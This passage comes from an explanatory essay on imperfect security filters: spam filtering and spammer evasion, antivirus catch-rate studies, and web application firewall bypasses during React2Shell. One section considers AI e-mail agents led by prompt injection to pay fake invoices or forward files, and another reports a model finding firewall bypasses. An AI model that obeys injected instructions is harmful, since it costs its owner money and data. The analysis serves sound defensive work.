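The filter combines the words with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 97% and "sexy" 99%. If each word counts as independent evidence, and a message is equally likely to be spam or not before anyone looks at it, a message with both words is spam with probability

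(0.97 × 0.99) ÷ (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01) = 99.97%.

Innocent words pull the score down. "Perl" and "Python" are programming languages, and because Graham's friends wrote about them and spammers didn't, each had a spam probability of 1%. Add both to the message and the score becomes

(0.97 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01) ÷ (0.97 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99) = about 25%.

Graham's filter scored each message using the fifteen words whose spam probabilities were furthest from 50%, and blocked it if the score was above 90%. Spam could therefore get through if its words kept the score low enough, and one did because it happened to be full of programming terms. Even so, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no good mail, though Graham had tested it only on his own messages.

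### Why the filter can't simply be stricter

Graham thought that, for most users, losing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. If *p* is the probability that a message is spam, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − *p*) from blocking it and *p* from delivering it. Blocking does less harm on average only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%, which is close to the threshold Graham chose. If losing a legitimate message were 1,000 times as bad, the threshold would be 99.9%, and more spam would get in.

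*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) measured the trade-off between blocking legitimate messages and missing spam, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. When the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was raised from 10 to 1,000, a standard filter blocked one legitimate message instead of two, but missed 165 spams instead of 94.

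Graham also noticed an early kind of false confidence, in which people trust a filter too much about the mail it blocks. As the filter improves, they check the spam folder less often, so they are more likely to miss a good message that lands there.

### Spammers add innocent words

Spammers soon learned to pad their messages with innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game between a spammer and a filter. In one version, the spammer knew the score the filter gave every word and could add up to 20 words to each message. The standard filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the padding and all of them afterwards.

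They then built a filter that accounts for this trick. For each incoming message, it works out which spams a spammer could have disguised to produce it, and counts their probability too. This filter missed 93 spams and blocked no good mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, it missed 164 spams, compared with 408 for the standard filter.

The recovery depended on the filter knowing the spammer's method and budget. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, considered it just as unrealistic for the spammer to know the filter perfectly, but they showed that a spammer can efficiently learn enough about some simple filters to evade them. The game also did not settle down when Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep taking turns. Retraining made the padding words look suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. The next retraining then made those words look innocent again, and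 the spammer went back to using them.

Much of the retraining came from users. Graham proposed giving everyone two delete buttons, one of them for spam, so that each person's filter would learn from that person's mail. A spammer who disguised a word by writing a zero for the letter "o" would only give the filter a clearer signal, since hardly anyone else spells it that way. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* reports 95% accuracy within a day of installing such a filter, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months. Personal filters were also harder to beat in bulk, because a word like "Perl" that helps spam get past a programmer's filter wouldn't help it get past a florist's.

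### What 348 million e-mails earned

Spammers got at best 15 responses per million emails, and could stay in business only because sending spam cost almost nothing. Graham argued that if filters lowered the response rate enough, "the spammers will actually stop sending it".

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, to measure how much spammers earned. Storm's master servers passed orders through relay machines to the computers that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight infected relays of their own and changed the web links in the orders that passed through them. Storm sent no extra spam as a result, but some of its messages now linked to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, where the researchers could count visitors.

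Researchers followed about 470 million e-mails in three campaigns sent by the Storm botnet. The largest advertised an online pharmacy, with 347,590,389 messages addressed over 26 days. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of these. They led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempts to buy, or about one for every 12.4 million messages addressed. The researchers' copy of the site returned an error at the checkout, so they assumed that each attempt would have become a sale. The 28 orders would have been worth $2,731.88.

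The pharmacy campaign brought in about $8 per million e-mails, of which the pharmacy would probably have kept half. Hiring someone to send spam cost just under $80 per million, and Kanich and colleagues calculated that this price would have had to be 20 times lower for the campaign to be worthwhile. They suspected that Storm's owners were running the campaign themselves, and that their profit margins were thin enough for a new defence to hurt them. Because the data covered only 28 sales from one campaign, they also warned against applying their rates elsewhere.

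Good filters protected the people who had them without putting spammers out of business. When Kanich and colleagues sent pharmacy spam to test accounts, about 7 in every 100,000 messages reached the inbox at Gmail, about 2 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. Yet they also cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day, and say that filtering had pushed spammers to send more. Graham (2002) predicted in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that spammers would give up if *everyone* had filters this good, but the Storm data showed many smaller mail domains with no effective filtering at all.

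### Three banks

A spammer who gets past the filter still has to collect the customer's money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They gathered nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and sorted those selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software into 45 sales programmes. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 received card authorisation and 56 settled.

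Only 13 banks collected the payments. Assuming that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume. A spammer could buy a new web address for under a dollar and find a new server almost immediately, but opening a new merchant account took days or weeks. Four months later, most of the programmes that had changed banks had moved to others among the 13.

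Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks. They didn't test the idea, but they thought issuers could update a blacklist faster than spammers could find new banks. Like a filter, this would leave spammers free to send whatever they liked, but it would target their income directly, and they couldn't get around it by rewording their messages.

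### A fake invoice looks like an invoice

Even in 2008, not all spam was advertising. Storm's other two campaigns tricked people into installing the Storm program itself. The researchers replaced it with a harmless program, which ran on 541 machines, or about 4.4 per million messages. That was more than 50 times the pharmacy's rate of sales, and each real installation would have given the criminals control of someone's computer.

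Business e-mail compromise causes far larger losses. In this fraud, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier, or takes over that person's real account, and asks for a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 such complaints in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion. They made up about 2.5% of all complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre and nearly 15% of the money lost. The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint, or 45 times what Storm's 348 million pharmacy e-mails would have earned.

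Filters struggle here because a fake invoice sent to an accounts department already looks like the department's ordinary mail. Graham reasoned that spammers would need that resemblance to beat a statistical filter, and that it is hard to achieve with a sales pitch. If the invoice comes from a supplier's hijacked account, the sender's address and phrasing may be right too. Card companies also have no merchant account to close, since most of the money leaves by wire transfer, as CyberScoop noted in its report on the FBI's figures.

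The FBI doesn't record how many of these messages passed through a filter, so its figures can't show how well filters stop fraud. They do show how misleading an overall success rate can be. Suppose a company receives a million unwanted e-mails, of which ten are fake invoices and the rest are adverts. If its filter stops 99.9% of the adverts and none of the invoices, it still stops about 99.9% of the unwanted e-mails. The thousand or so adverts that get through waste perhaps 17 minutes, at a second each, but paying a single fake invoice could cost $123,000. A finance director who takes the 99.9% as a measure of protection against fraud has false confidence, even though the number is accurate.

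### When an AI agent reads the mail

Imperfect filters were good enough against advertising because each missed message took up a second or so of the user's time, spammers sent similar pitches to millions of people and earned very little per message, and users quickly corrected the filter's mistakes. How many of these conditions hold for an AI agent that reads e-mail depends partly on what its owner lets it do.

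A successful prompt injection does little harm if the agent only sorts mail, but if the agent can pay invoices, the victim could lose as much money as in business e-mail compromise. The people who received spam were also a second line of defence. Only 28 of the 10,522 visits to Storm's pharmacy led to an attempted purchase. An agent that has accepted an injected instruction may carry it out within seconds, unless a person has to approve the action.

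Attackers can send prompt injections in bulk, as they did spam, which gives filter makers plenty of copies to learn from. But the profit margins could be much higher than spam's. Suppose an injected instruction extracts $100 from one mailbox in a million. That success rate is lower than Storm's malware had, but it would bring in $100 per million e-mails, more than the $80 that spammers charged to send them in 2008. A criminal could then hire a spam network at a profit, which the pharmacy's sellers apparently could not.

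User feedback is probably the hardest feature of spam filtering to reproduce for agents. Someone who sees an advert for pills can recognise it as spam and report it. An agent's owner may never open the message that misled it, because the agent reads their mail for them, and they may not notice that it has forwarded a file to a stranger. Without a report from the owner, the filter has nothing to learn from. Companies may likewise not discover a fake invoice until the real supplier asks to be paid.

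An agent has an advantage over a human reader because its filter can be much stricter. A spam filter may permanently lose a good message by blocking it, but an agent's filter can pass anything doubtful to the owner to read. If a missed injection would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary hand-over, the filter should hand over every message with more than about a 0.1% chance of containing one. Whether this is practical depends on how much harmless mail scores above 0.1%, because an owner who has to read most of the mail gains little from the agent.

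## Did antivirus software reduce infections?

Antivirus software has less room for error than a spam filter, because one missed piece of malware (malicious software) can take over the computer. Cohen proved that no program can detect every virus, but people still bought antivirus software, and for decades the standard advice to anyone with a new Windows computer was to install a scanner. It is surprisingly hard to find out whether following that advice reduced infections.

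### How scanners recognise malware, and how malware writers respond

The oldest antivirus method uses signatures. An analyst takes a known piece of malware, picks out a sequence of bytes that harmless programs don't contain, and adds this signature to a list that the vendor sends to its customers. The scanner compares each file with the list. This is fast and raises few false alarms, but it works only on malware that somebody has already caught, or on close variants of it.

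Behaviour detection monitors what a program does. A program that encrypts hundreds of documents in a minute may well be ransomware, whatever its code looks like, but it may also be a backup tool. The scanner also has to let a program start running before it can classify it.

Reputation detection uses a file's history, such as who published it and how many other computers have it. Files that no other customer has seen are suspicious, but they can include legitimate programs that small developers have just released. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) describes how vendors added these methods to signatures and moved much of the checking to online databases, which receive a steady supply of reports from millions of customers' computers.

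Malware writers responded with "crypting" services, which the journalist Brian Krebs described in Krebs on Security (2014). A crypting service scans a customer's malware with every antivirus tool on the market. It then encrypts and rearranges the code so that the file hardly resembles the version the scanners caught, and repeats both steps until no scanner detects it. Some services are fully automatic. At set intervals, a program collects the malware from the criminal's server, replaces it with a newly disguised copy, and sends a message when the copy is ready.

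Crypting changes a malware file so that it no longer matches any signature, but the malware still does the same thing when it runs. Criminals can do this because they can privately test their files on the same scanners their victims use. According to Krebs, crypting is the main reason a scanner will very probably miss a malicious attachment opened in the first 12 to 24 hours after criminals send it out. Vendors then start to catch up, so a scanner is much more likely to detect the same attachment a week later. Krebs still considered antivirus useful, partly because some criminals don't use a crypting service and others use a bad one.

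### Ranum's thirty programs

Marcus Ranum, who had written a firewall product in 1994, thought the whole approach was a mistake and called it "enumerating badness" in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). A typical antivirus product of the time recognised over 75,000 viruses, whereas Ranum's computer had about 30 legitimate programs. He argued that it would be far easier to list the 30 and let nothing else run. Such a list, called an allowlist, doesn't have to grow whenever a criminal writes a new virus, and crypting services don't help attackers get past it, because a disguised file is still not on the list.

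Executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program on them. He asked how they could call themselves chief technology officers if they had no idea what their technology was doing. That is a fair reply to a company that decides what its staff may run, but it doesn't work for people at home. The 50 home users whom Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues followed for four months installed an average of 70 applications each, so somebody would have had to approve a new program for each of them every couple of days. If the users had approved programs themselves, they would probably have let in many that they should have kept out, since several of them installed unwanted browser toolbars without realising it.

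An allowlist of programs also doesn't control what the permitted programs do. A word processor can run commands hidden in a document, and a browser runs code from the websites it visits. Blocking both would stop many attacks, but also a lot of ordinary work.

Allowlisting has succeeded where the list is short and one organisation controls it. The owners of an online banking site wanted to divert known attacks, but Ranum persuaded them to divert every request that didn't match a complete list of correctly formed addresses. He reported that the site had "withstood the test of time quite well". Australia's signals intelligence agency put application allowlisting among the top four of its 35 recommended defences, as a commenter on Krebs on Security pointed out. An iPhone normally runs only programs that Apple has approved, and most owners don't seem to mind. The owner of an AI agent can also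 allowlist its actions, for instance by listing the suppliers it may pay, but nobody can list all the harmless sentences it might read.

### "Antivirus is dead"

In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, a leading antivirus company, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus "is dead" and estimated that it caught about 45% of attacks. *No, anti-virus software isn’t dead (yet)* (Hackett, 2014) gives the estimate as "more than 45 percent" of threats and quotes Dye clarifying that he meant antivirus was not enough by itself.

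Dye was also talking about money. Antivirus products still brought in over 40% of Symantec's revenue, but that revenue was falling, and the company soon announced two new premium security services for businesses. Vinnie Liu, a security consultant, told Hackett that the only dead things about antivirus were "its revenue and growth prospects". In *Is Antivirus Dead?* (Schneier on Security, 2014), Bruce Schneier replied that antivirus fails against the growing share of malware designed to get past it, but protects people from unsophisticated attacks, which he called the "background radiation" of the internet.

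A scanner's catch rate therefore depends on the mix of attacks, like that of the spam filter that stopped adverts but not fake invoices. The same scanner could catch 45% or 95% of malware, depending on how much of it a crypting service had just disguised.

### Fifty laptops in Montreal

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues tried to measure how well antivirus software works in ordinary use. From November 2011 to February 2012, 50 people used identical Windows 7 laptops running the same Trend Micro antivirus product, which updated itself daily. Once a month, the researchers checked each laptop with other tools for anything the product had missed. Trend Micro paid for part of the study.

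The product detected 95 different threats, on 19 of the laptops, so 38% of the users had been exposed to something. The researchers found another 20 threats that it had missed, on 10 laptops, and on this count 20% of the users were infected. The product's catch rate was therefore

95 ÷ (95 + 20) = 83%.

Two commercial laboratories tested the same product in the same period and reported scores of 98% and 99%. Laboratories generally run automated tests on a collection of malware, without a user who might install software, ignore warnings or search for pirated films.

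However, "infected" is a strong word for some of these laptops, because twelve of the missed threats were only unwanted software, such as toolbars that changed the browser's home page. Seven others were adware, and one was a fake antivirus program. If only these last eight count as malware, 12% of users were infected and the catch rate rises to 92%. Months later, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues used the product to scan the 19 missed files they had captured, and it still flagged none of them, possibly because Trend Micro did not regard them as malware. But the product may also have missed threats that the researchers' own tools did not find.

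The 38% also doesn't measure how many people the product protected from infection. The researchers reasoned that, if their users were typical, about one new computer in three would have been infected within four months without antivirus. But a blocked threat would not always have caused an infection. In late 2013, for example, the Autorun family of worms was the fifth most common threat that Microsoft's products detected on Windows 7 and Windows 8, even though the trick it used to spread no longer worked on either.

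Each month, users rated the product's protection at between 7.5 and 7.8 out of 10 on average. Over the whole study, those with a missed threat gave it 7.1 and those without gave it 7.8, a difference that could be due to chance. In the questionnaires about missed threats, roughly half the answers reported nothing strange about the computer, so people with an infected laptop often had no reason to lower their opinion of the product. But that opinion may not have been wrong, since a rating of 7 or 8 doesn't seem excessive for a product that catches 83% of threats.

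### Microsoft's millions and a university's thousands

Everyone in the Montreal study had antivirus, so the study can't show what happens to people without antivirus. Microsoft had data on both groups, and its *Malware Infections 5.5 Times More Likely Without Antivirus Software* (2013) compared going without antivirus to leaving the front door unlocked.

Windows runs the Malicious Software Removal Tool in the background each month to remove certain common kinds of malware. If the owner has agreed to share data, the tool also records whether the computer has an up-to-date scanner running. Alyias, Batchelder and colleagues (2013), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 14*, classed about 24% of computers as unprotected in the second half of 2012. Each month, the tool removed malware from between 11.6 and 13.6 of every 1,000 unprotected computers, and from between 1.4 and 3.8 of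 every 1,000 protected ones. Protected computers had roughly one fewer infection per hundred computers each month.

Among computers with the same version of Windows, Alyias and colleagues found that unprotected ones had at least 3.7 times the infection rate of protected ones, so the difference was not just due to unprotected computers having older, weaker versions.

At one university, Windows devices with antivirus software were more likely to show signs of compromise than those without it. In *Measuring Security Practices and How They Impact Security*, DeKoven, Randall and colleagues (2019) monitored the network traffic of 15,291 laptops and desktops in student residences for six months. They used the traffic to work out which software each computer was running, and the campus's intrusion detection system to find computers that were behaving as if an attacker had got in. A later version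 of the paper, *Measuring Security Practices*, reports signs of compromise on 7% of the Windows devices with antivirus and 4% of those without.

### How both results can be right

In both studies, people chose antivirus software themselves or got it with their computer, so those who had it may have differed from those who didn't in other ways that affected their risk.

Differences between users could bias the results in either direction. Careful people may be more likely to renew their antivirus and less likely to click on strange links, which would make the software look more effective in Microsoft's data than it is. Heavy internet users may be more likely to install antivirus because they know they take risks, which would make it look less effective. The compromised devices on the campus did visit more websites than the others and were more likely to use file-sharing networks.

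Suppose that antivirus halves everyone's risk, from 16% to 8% for heavy users and from 2% to 1% for light users. Suppose also that a campus has 700 computers with antivirus and 700 without, and that heavy users own 600 of the first group but only 100 of the second:

| | Heavy users compromised | Light users compromised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With antivirus | 8% of 600 = 48 | 1% of 100 = 1 | 49 of 700 = 7% |
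| Without antivirus | 16% of 100 = 16 | 2% of 600 = 12 | 28 of 700 = 4% |

Software that works well for everyone who has it can produce the university's percentages, but only if the groups are very different, so heavy use is probably not the whole explanation.

Infection can also affect who has antivirus. Alyias and colleagues mention that some malware secretly disables the scanner. Microsoft then counts a protected computer infected this way as unprotected, which inflates the ratio. Students on the campus may instead have installed antivirus after they were attacked, which would have the opposite effect. DeKoven and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that people became more careful about updates. Compromised devices took an average of 18.9 days to update the Chrome browser before the incident and 14.2 days afterwards.

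The label "without antivirus" may have been unreliable on the campus. The university nominally required students in its residences to have antivirus, and DeKoven and colleagues could recognise only 12 products, so they would have counted a computer with any other scanner as having none.

The studies also counted different infections. Microsoft's tool looks for widespread malware that Microsoft, and probably other vendors, already know about, so antivirus software should do well by this measure. The campus system looked for suspicious traffic from computers that an attacker had already taken over. As *Measuring Security Practices* points out, most of the compromised devices had by definition met malware their antivirus didn't catch.

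An accident in 2013 showed how much the choice of measure matters. A browser add-on called Browser Protector had been around since at least 2011 without doing any harm, and many vendors let it through. Microsoft then discovered that some versions were secretly installing a program that made money from fake clicks on advertisements. In December it added the add-on to its removal tool, under the name Rotbrow. Unprotected computers had been 6.7 times as likely to be infected as protected ones in the third quarter of the year. In the fourth they were only twice as likely, largely because the tool had begun to count something that many scanners had been ignoring for months or years. (Ranum's allowlist might have let it in too, since for two years it had looked like a legitimate program.)

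Some of Microsoft's later data allows a slightly fairer comparison, because it includes people whose antivirus had expired. Many had bought a computer with a free trial and never paid for the subscription, so the software kept running without updates. According to Microsoft's *Your Antivirus protection has expired. So what?*, computers with expired antivirus were four times as likely to be infected as those with current software, and hardly better off than those with none. People who let a subscription lapse may also be less careful in other ways. Still, the result is what one would expect if antivirus works mainly by keeping up with new malware. These owners could easily have believed they were still protected.

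Antivirus software probably did reduce infections with common malware. The gap Microsoft found between protected and unprotected computers is large, persists within each version of Windows, and has a plausible mechanism. But the true reduction could be much smaller than 5.5-fold, and these figures are little guide to how well scanners stop malware designed to evade them.

### What a randomised trial would add

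Medical researchers deal with this problem by choosing at random who gets the treatment. Choosing at random which computers get antivirus would spread heavy users and careful users about evenly across both groups. Researchers would also have to check every computer for infections in the same way, using tools independent of the antivirus being tested.

Anil Somayaji and others proposed such trials in 2009, and the Montreal study was a first attempt at one, although it had no comparison group. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues knew of no other published trial that deployed an antivirus product and followed its users. One obstacle is that such trials need many computers. At the infection rates Microsoft measured in 2012, researchers who split the 50 laptops into two equal groups could have expected about one infection in the unprotected group over four months and none in the other, a difference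 that could easily be due to chance. With 2,500 computers in each group, they could have expected about 125 infections in the unprotected group and 23 in the other. Help Net Security's *How human behavior affects malware and defense measures* reported plans for a second phase with hundreds of users, which might be enough if the researchers again counted adware and toolbars, because those are much more common.

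A trial could also compare what people with and without antivirus download, to test whether having it leads them to take more risks. Scanners may protect even people who don't have them, by making mass-market malware less profitable. The trial would not measure this benefit, because both groups would receive it.

### When the scanner is the weak point

A scanner can also create new ways to attack a computer. It has to open every file that arrives, including hostile ones, and interpret dozens of file formats, usually with extensive privileges. A mistake in the scanner's code can give an attacker control of the computer even if the owner has done nothing wrong.

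Robert O'Callahan, a former engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought this was reason enough to get rid of most antivirus software. In *Disable Your Antivirus Software (Except Microsoft's)* (2017), he saw "negligible evidence" that the major non-Microsoft products improved security overall, though he allowed that they might help somewhat on outdated versions of Windows.

Four months later, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Google found a serious flaw in the scanner that O'Callahan had exempted. An attacker could e-mail a specially made file, which Microsoft's scanner would inspect automatically. The inspection triggered the flaw and let the attacker run any program with full control of the computer. The victim didn't have to read the e-mail or open the file. Microsoft released a fix within days.

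Whether flaws like this outweigh the benefits depends on how often attackers use them. Microsoft's comparison of protected and unprotected computers should include any common malware that got in through a scanner, and the protected computers still did much better. But the comparison would not show a spy using such a flaw against a few chosen victims, so an organisation that expects to face spies has more reason than a family to worry about its scanner.

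Criminals also exploit people's trust in antivirus software. The fake antivirus program in the Montreal study, called AV Security Scanner, repeatedly displayed warnings about harmful software, shut down every application except web browsers, and prompted the user for payment details. The user became suspicious and called the researchers. Such fakes were common enough for Microsoft to track several families of them, some of which imitated Windows' own security screens.

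### The scanner that comes with Windows

Windows has had a real-time scanner switched on by default since Windows 8, released in 2012. Alyias and colleagues reported that 7 to 8% of Windows 8 computers lacked up-to-date protection in the system's first couple of months, compared with about 24% of all computers. The difference may be partly because owners and malware had had little time to switch the scanner off.

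The scanner, now called Microsoft Defender, has since gained a much better reputation. In *Good Enough Is Great*, a memo on good practice for Windows users, Murphy (2026) describes it as one of the best products on the market and considers the old advice to buy antivirus out of date. This is one adviser's opinion, not a measurement of infections, but it shows how the decision has changed. Most evidence from the 2010s compares antivirus with no antivirus, whereas a Windows user in 2026 usually chooses between Defender and a paid replacement.

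A built-in scanner has no subscription to lapse, so its users are less likely to go unprotected without knowing it. But malware that gets past one copy can get past them all, and a guardrail that many companies share has the same drawback.

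## What happened when websites could install a filter instead of fixing their code?

Website owners can often fix their site's own code, for instance by adopting parameterised queries, whereas most people who buy antivirus software can't repair Windows themselves. But fixing code takes programmers and time, and for more than twenty years owners have been able to buy a quicker option, a web application firewall (WAF), which blocks requests that look like attacks before they reach the site. Websites are therefore a good place to check whether partial defences lead people to leave real fixes undone.

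### How a WAF inspects a request

When someone submits a form on a website, the browser sends a request containing an address, headers that describe the contents, and a body with what the person typed. A web application firewall (WAF) receives the request first, splits it into parts and checks them against a list of rules. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that blocks any request in which a certain field contains `DROP TABLE`, the SQL command for deleting a table. If no rule matches, the WAF passes the request on to the website. Providers update their rules as new attacks appear, and more advanced WAFs also use machine learning.

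Rules like this have the same problems as a spam filter's. An attacker can reword the attack, and a forum for database programmers would have to let its members write `DROP TABLE`.

A WAF also has to predict how the application behind it will interpret the request. Suppose an office guard has orders to turn away letters dated in March, and a letter arrives dated 04/03/2026. The guard, who is American, reads the date as April 3 and lets the letter in. The clerk inside, who is British, reads it as 4 March. Both readings are reasonable, and studying the letter for longer would not have changed the guard's decision.

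Web requests can be ambiguous in many ways, because the standards are complicated and programs handle rare or malformed cases differently. If a web application firewall (WAF) and the application it protects divide a request differently, the WAF may inspect a harmless part while the application acts on a harmful one.

Akhavani and colleagues searched for such disagreements automatically. They varied only the text around the attack and sent 373,670 requests through five well-known WAFs to small applications built with six common frameworks. They confirmed 1,207 bypasses, about one for every 310 requests, and got past every WAF except Amazon's. They tested the WAFs on default settings, so a careful administrator might have done better. Their program was also built to produce confusing requests, so the ratio doesn't estimate how much real attack traffic gets through, but an attacker needs only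 one bypass that works.

They also built a tool that either rewrites a request in strict standard form or rejects it, and it stopped every bypass they had found. The tool removes ambiguity about what a request says, but the filter still has to be able to recognise which requests to block.

### The card industry's either/or

Companies that handle card payments must follow PCI DSS, a security standard from a council set up by American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa. Requirement 6.6 of the standard offered two ways to protect a web application against known attacks. A company could have specialists review all its custom code for common vulnerabilities, or install an application firewall. The requirement was a recommendation until 30 June 2008, when it became compulsory.

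Ivan Ristic, who wrote the open-source WAF ModSecurity and made a living from such products, stood to gain from the rule. But in *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?* (February 2008), Ristic worried that companies would buy a WAF because it was the "less ugly choice" next to a long and expensive code review. Ristic thought they should do both. Companies might also install a WAF and then not actively use it. An owner can set one to record suspicious requests without blocking them, which gives no protection if nobody reads the records.

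That October, the PCI Security Standards Council agreed in *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) that using both a review and a web application firewall (WAF) was ideal, but accepted that this might cost too much. It also described a cheaper way to satisfy the review option. Instead of reading the code, a company could test the running application for vulnerabilities, with or without an automated scanner, and fix what it found. Qualified employees could do the testing if they were independent of the people who managed the application. The Council thought that doing this properly before the application went online could protect it at least as well as a WAF.

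The Council separately required companies to write secure code, even if they installed a WAF. It wrote that installing one "does not eliminate the need for a secure software development process", and that buying a suitable product did not guarantee compliance unless the company also configured and monitored it properly. But an auditor can much more easily confirm that a company has a WAF than that its programmers have been careful, so the duty to write secure code may well have received less attention.

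Ristic's fear was a prediction, though it carries some weight because he stood to gain from the rule. SQL injection's second place in MITRE's 2025 ranking is what we would expect if he was right. But MITRE's list covers all kinds of software, much of which has never handled a card payment, so it is weak evidence of the effect of requirement 6.6.

Under version 4.0.1 of the standard, companies can no longer use a code review in place of a filter. Since 31 March 2025, requirement 6.4.2 has obliged them to protect their public web applications with an automated tool that continually detects and prevents attacks, which usually means a WAF. The tool must be running and up to date, and it must either block attacks or raise alerts that somebody investigates immediately, so a neglected WAF of the kind Ristic described would fail. Companies with a WAF must still write secure code under requirement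 6.2 and install patches for critical vulnerabilities within one month under requirement 6.3.

### React2Shell

In December 2025 WAFs faced an unusually public test. React is a widely used library for building web pages, and Next.js is a framework that the hosting company Vercel builds on React. According to Deno's *React Server Functions / Next.js Vulnerability*, a security researcher told React's creator, Meta, about a flaw in React's server-side code on 29 November. The flaw let anyone on the internet run commands of their choice on a server by sending it a single specially made request, without logging in. It got the highest possible severity score and the nickname React2Shell.

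The React team published the flaw and a patch four days later. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* describes how Vercel and other providers used those days to put protections in place before attackers heard about the problem. Cloudflare (2025), which filters traffic for many websites, turned on a new WAF rule for all its customers, including those on free plans, but still urged them to update React immediately. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) called upgrading "the only complete fix", and Fastly, another provider, also told its customers to install the patched versions.

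The early rules soon needed more work. A working exploit began to circulate about 30 hours after the announcement, according to the discoverer's website, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). Vercel added rules on 5 December to cover new attack patterns. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* lists a second rule aimed at bypasses, and its *WAF Release* (2025) shows that the company was still improving that rule on 10 December. CyberScoop reports that by the middle of the month there were nearly 200 working public exploits, and the security company Palo Alto Networks had confirmed that attacks had affected more than 60 organisations.

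WAF providers rarely move this fast. BetaNews' *Over half of public vulnerabilities bypass web application firewalls* reports that Miggo, a security company, tested leading WAFs against more than 360 publicly known flaws. Miggo found that 52% bypassed the WAFs, and that providers took an average of 41 days to publish a rule for a specific flaw. Miggo sells a faster way to produce such rules, so it benefits from unflattering numbers. But if the numbers are roughly right, an owner who relies on the WAF to deal with a newly published flaw will often have no specific protection for weeks, even when a patch is already available.

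### A million dollars for ways round the filter

On 5 December Vercel offered $25,000 for a serious way round its protections and $50,000 for a critical one. After the first weekend Malte Ubl of Vercel wrote, in a post that leonardomso shared, that he counted 15 successful bypasses and expected to pay $750,000. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) later reported that the company had worked with 116 researchers, paid out over $1 million and updated its web application firewall 20 times in 48 hours.

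CyberScoop also reports 20 distinct bypasses, but mtlynch, in *The React2Shell Story and What Happened Next.js*, quotes one of the flaw's finders, who wrote that Vercel ended up paying for 23. Twenty bounties of $50,000 total exactly $1 million, so "over $1 million" fits the higher count slightly better.

Hacktron's *$170k in Bypasses* (2026) is an account by a team that took part. The team found three bypasses, and when it checked again half a day later, Vercel had changed the WAF. The team soon got past the new version too. Most of its methods made the WAF and the server interpret the same request differently, and the team became convinced that there were too many possible disagreements to remove one at a time.

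Vercel probably reached the same conclusion. Judging by the WAF's behaviour, Hacktron thinks it eventually stopped dividing requests into parts and instead searched the whole raw text for signs of the attack. Differences in how the WAF and the server parsed a request then no longer mattered, but the filter became slower and probably raised more false alarms. Vercel still had an easier job than most providers, because its customers' sites run on fairly uniform server software that it controls, whereas a WAF sold to everyone has to work with many different servers.

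After the contest, Hacktron tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, on the same problem. Models given only an example of the attack made mostly fruitless attempts. But when the team supplied WAF code and a private copy of the whole set-up to test on, Gemini found every bypass the team had found by hand. Far more capable models have appeared since, so a provider can no longer assume that finding a bypass takes a skilled team several days.

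Vercel's technology chief, Talha Tariq, told CyberScoop that the bounties were the "best million dollars spent". That seems plausible, because one bypass could have worked against every unpatched site that relied on Vercel's WAF, and attackers would have looked for bypasses whether or not Vercel paid anybody to find them first.

### What did the filter miss?

Vercel says its WAF blocked over 6 million attempts to exploit React2Shell on vulnerable sites in the weeks after the announcement, including 2.3 million in a single day. Calculating the WAF's success rate would also require the number of attacks it missed. WAF owners usually can't count those, because an attack the WAF fails to recognise looks like ordinary traffic.

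Vercel could count them because it had a second defence, on the machines that run its customers' code. This was meant to prevent an attacker's request from running commands even if the request got past the WAF. Suppose the WAF blocks *B* attacks and the second defence catches another *M*. The WAF's miss rate is then

*M* ÷ (*B* + *M*).

With 6 million blocked, the miss rate would be about 0.01% if the second defence had caught 600 attacks, and about 1% if it had caught 60,000. Vercel concluded from its data that the WAF had been "extraordinarily effective", and Ubl called it "very effective". Both phrases would fit a miss rate of 0.01%, but some people might also use them for 1%, which is a hundred times as many missed attacks. A customer would need the actual miss rate to decide how urgently to patch.

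Even the exact rate would mostly reflect crude attacks. Criminals probably sent many of those 6 million requests by script, using a handful of published exploits, and once a WAF can detect an exploit, it can block any number of copies. The bounty hunters were skilled people trying to bypass this particular WAF, and they succeeded at least 20 times. So the WAF could have stopped 99.99% of attacks and still have been unreliable against a determined expert. The formula also leaves out any attack that got past both defences.

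The second defence made a bypass much less dangerous. jrsyo, a Vercel engineer who helped move a vast number of old deployments to the protected software, was disappointed that people took the bounty programme to mean that the WAF was Vercel's last line of defence. The discoverer's website warned that scanners were reporting some sites as vulnerable because they had an old version of React, even though the host had already protected them with the second defence.

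### Twenty-five minutes of errors

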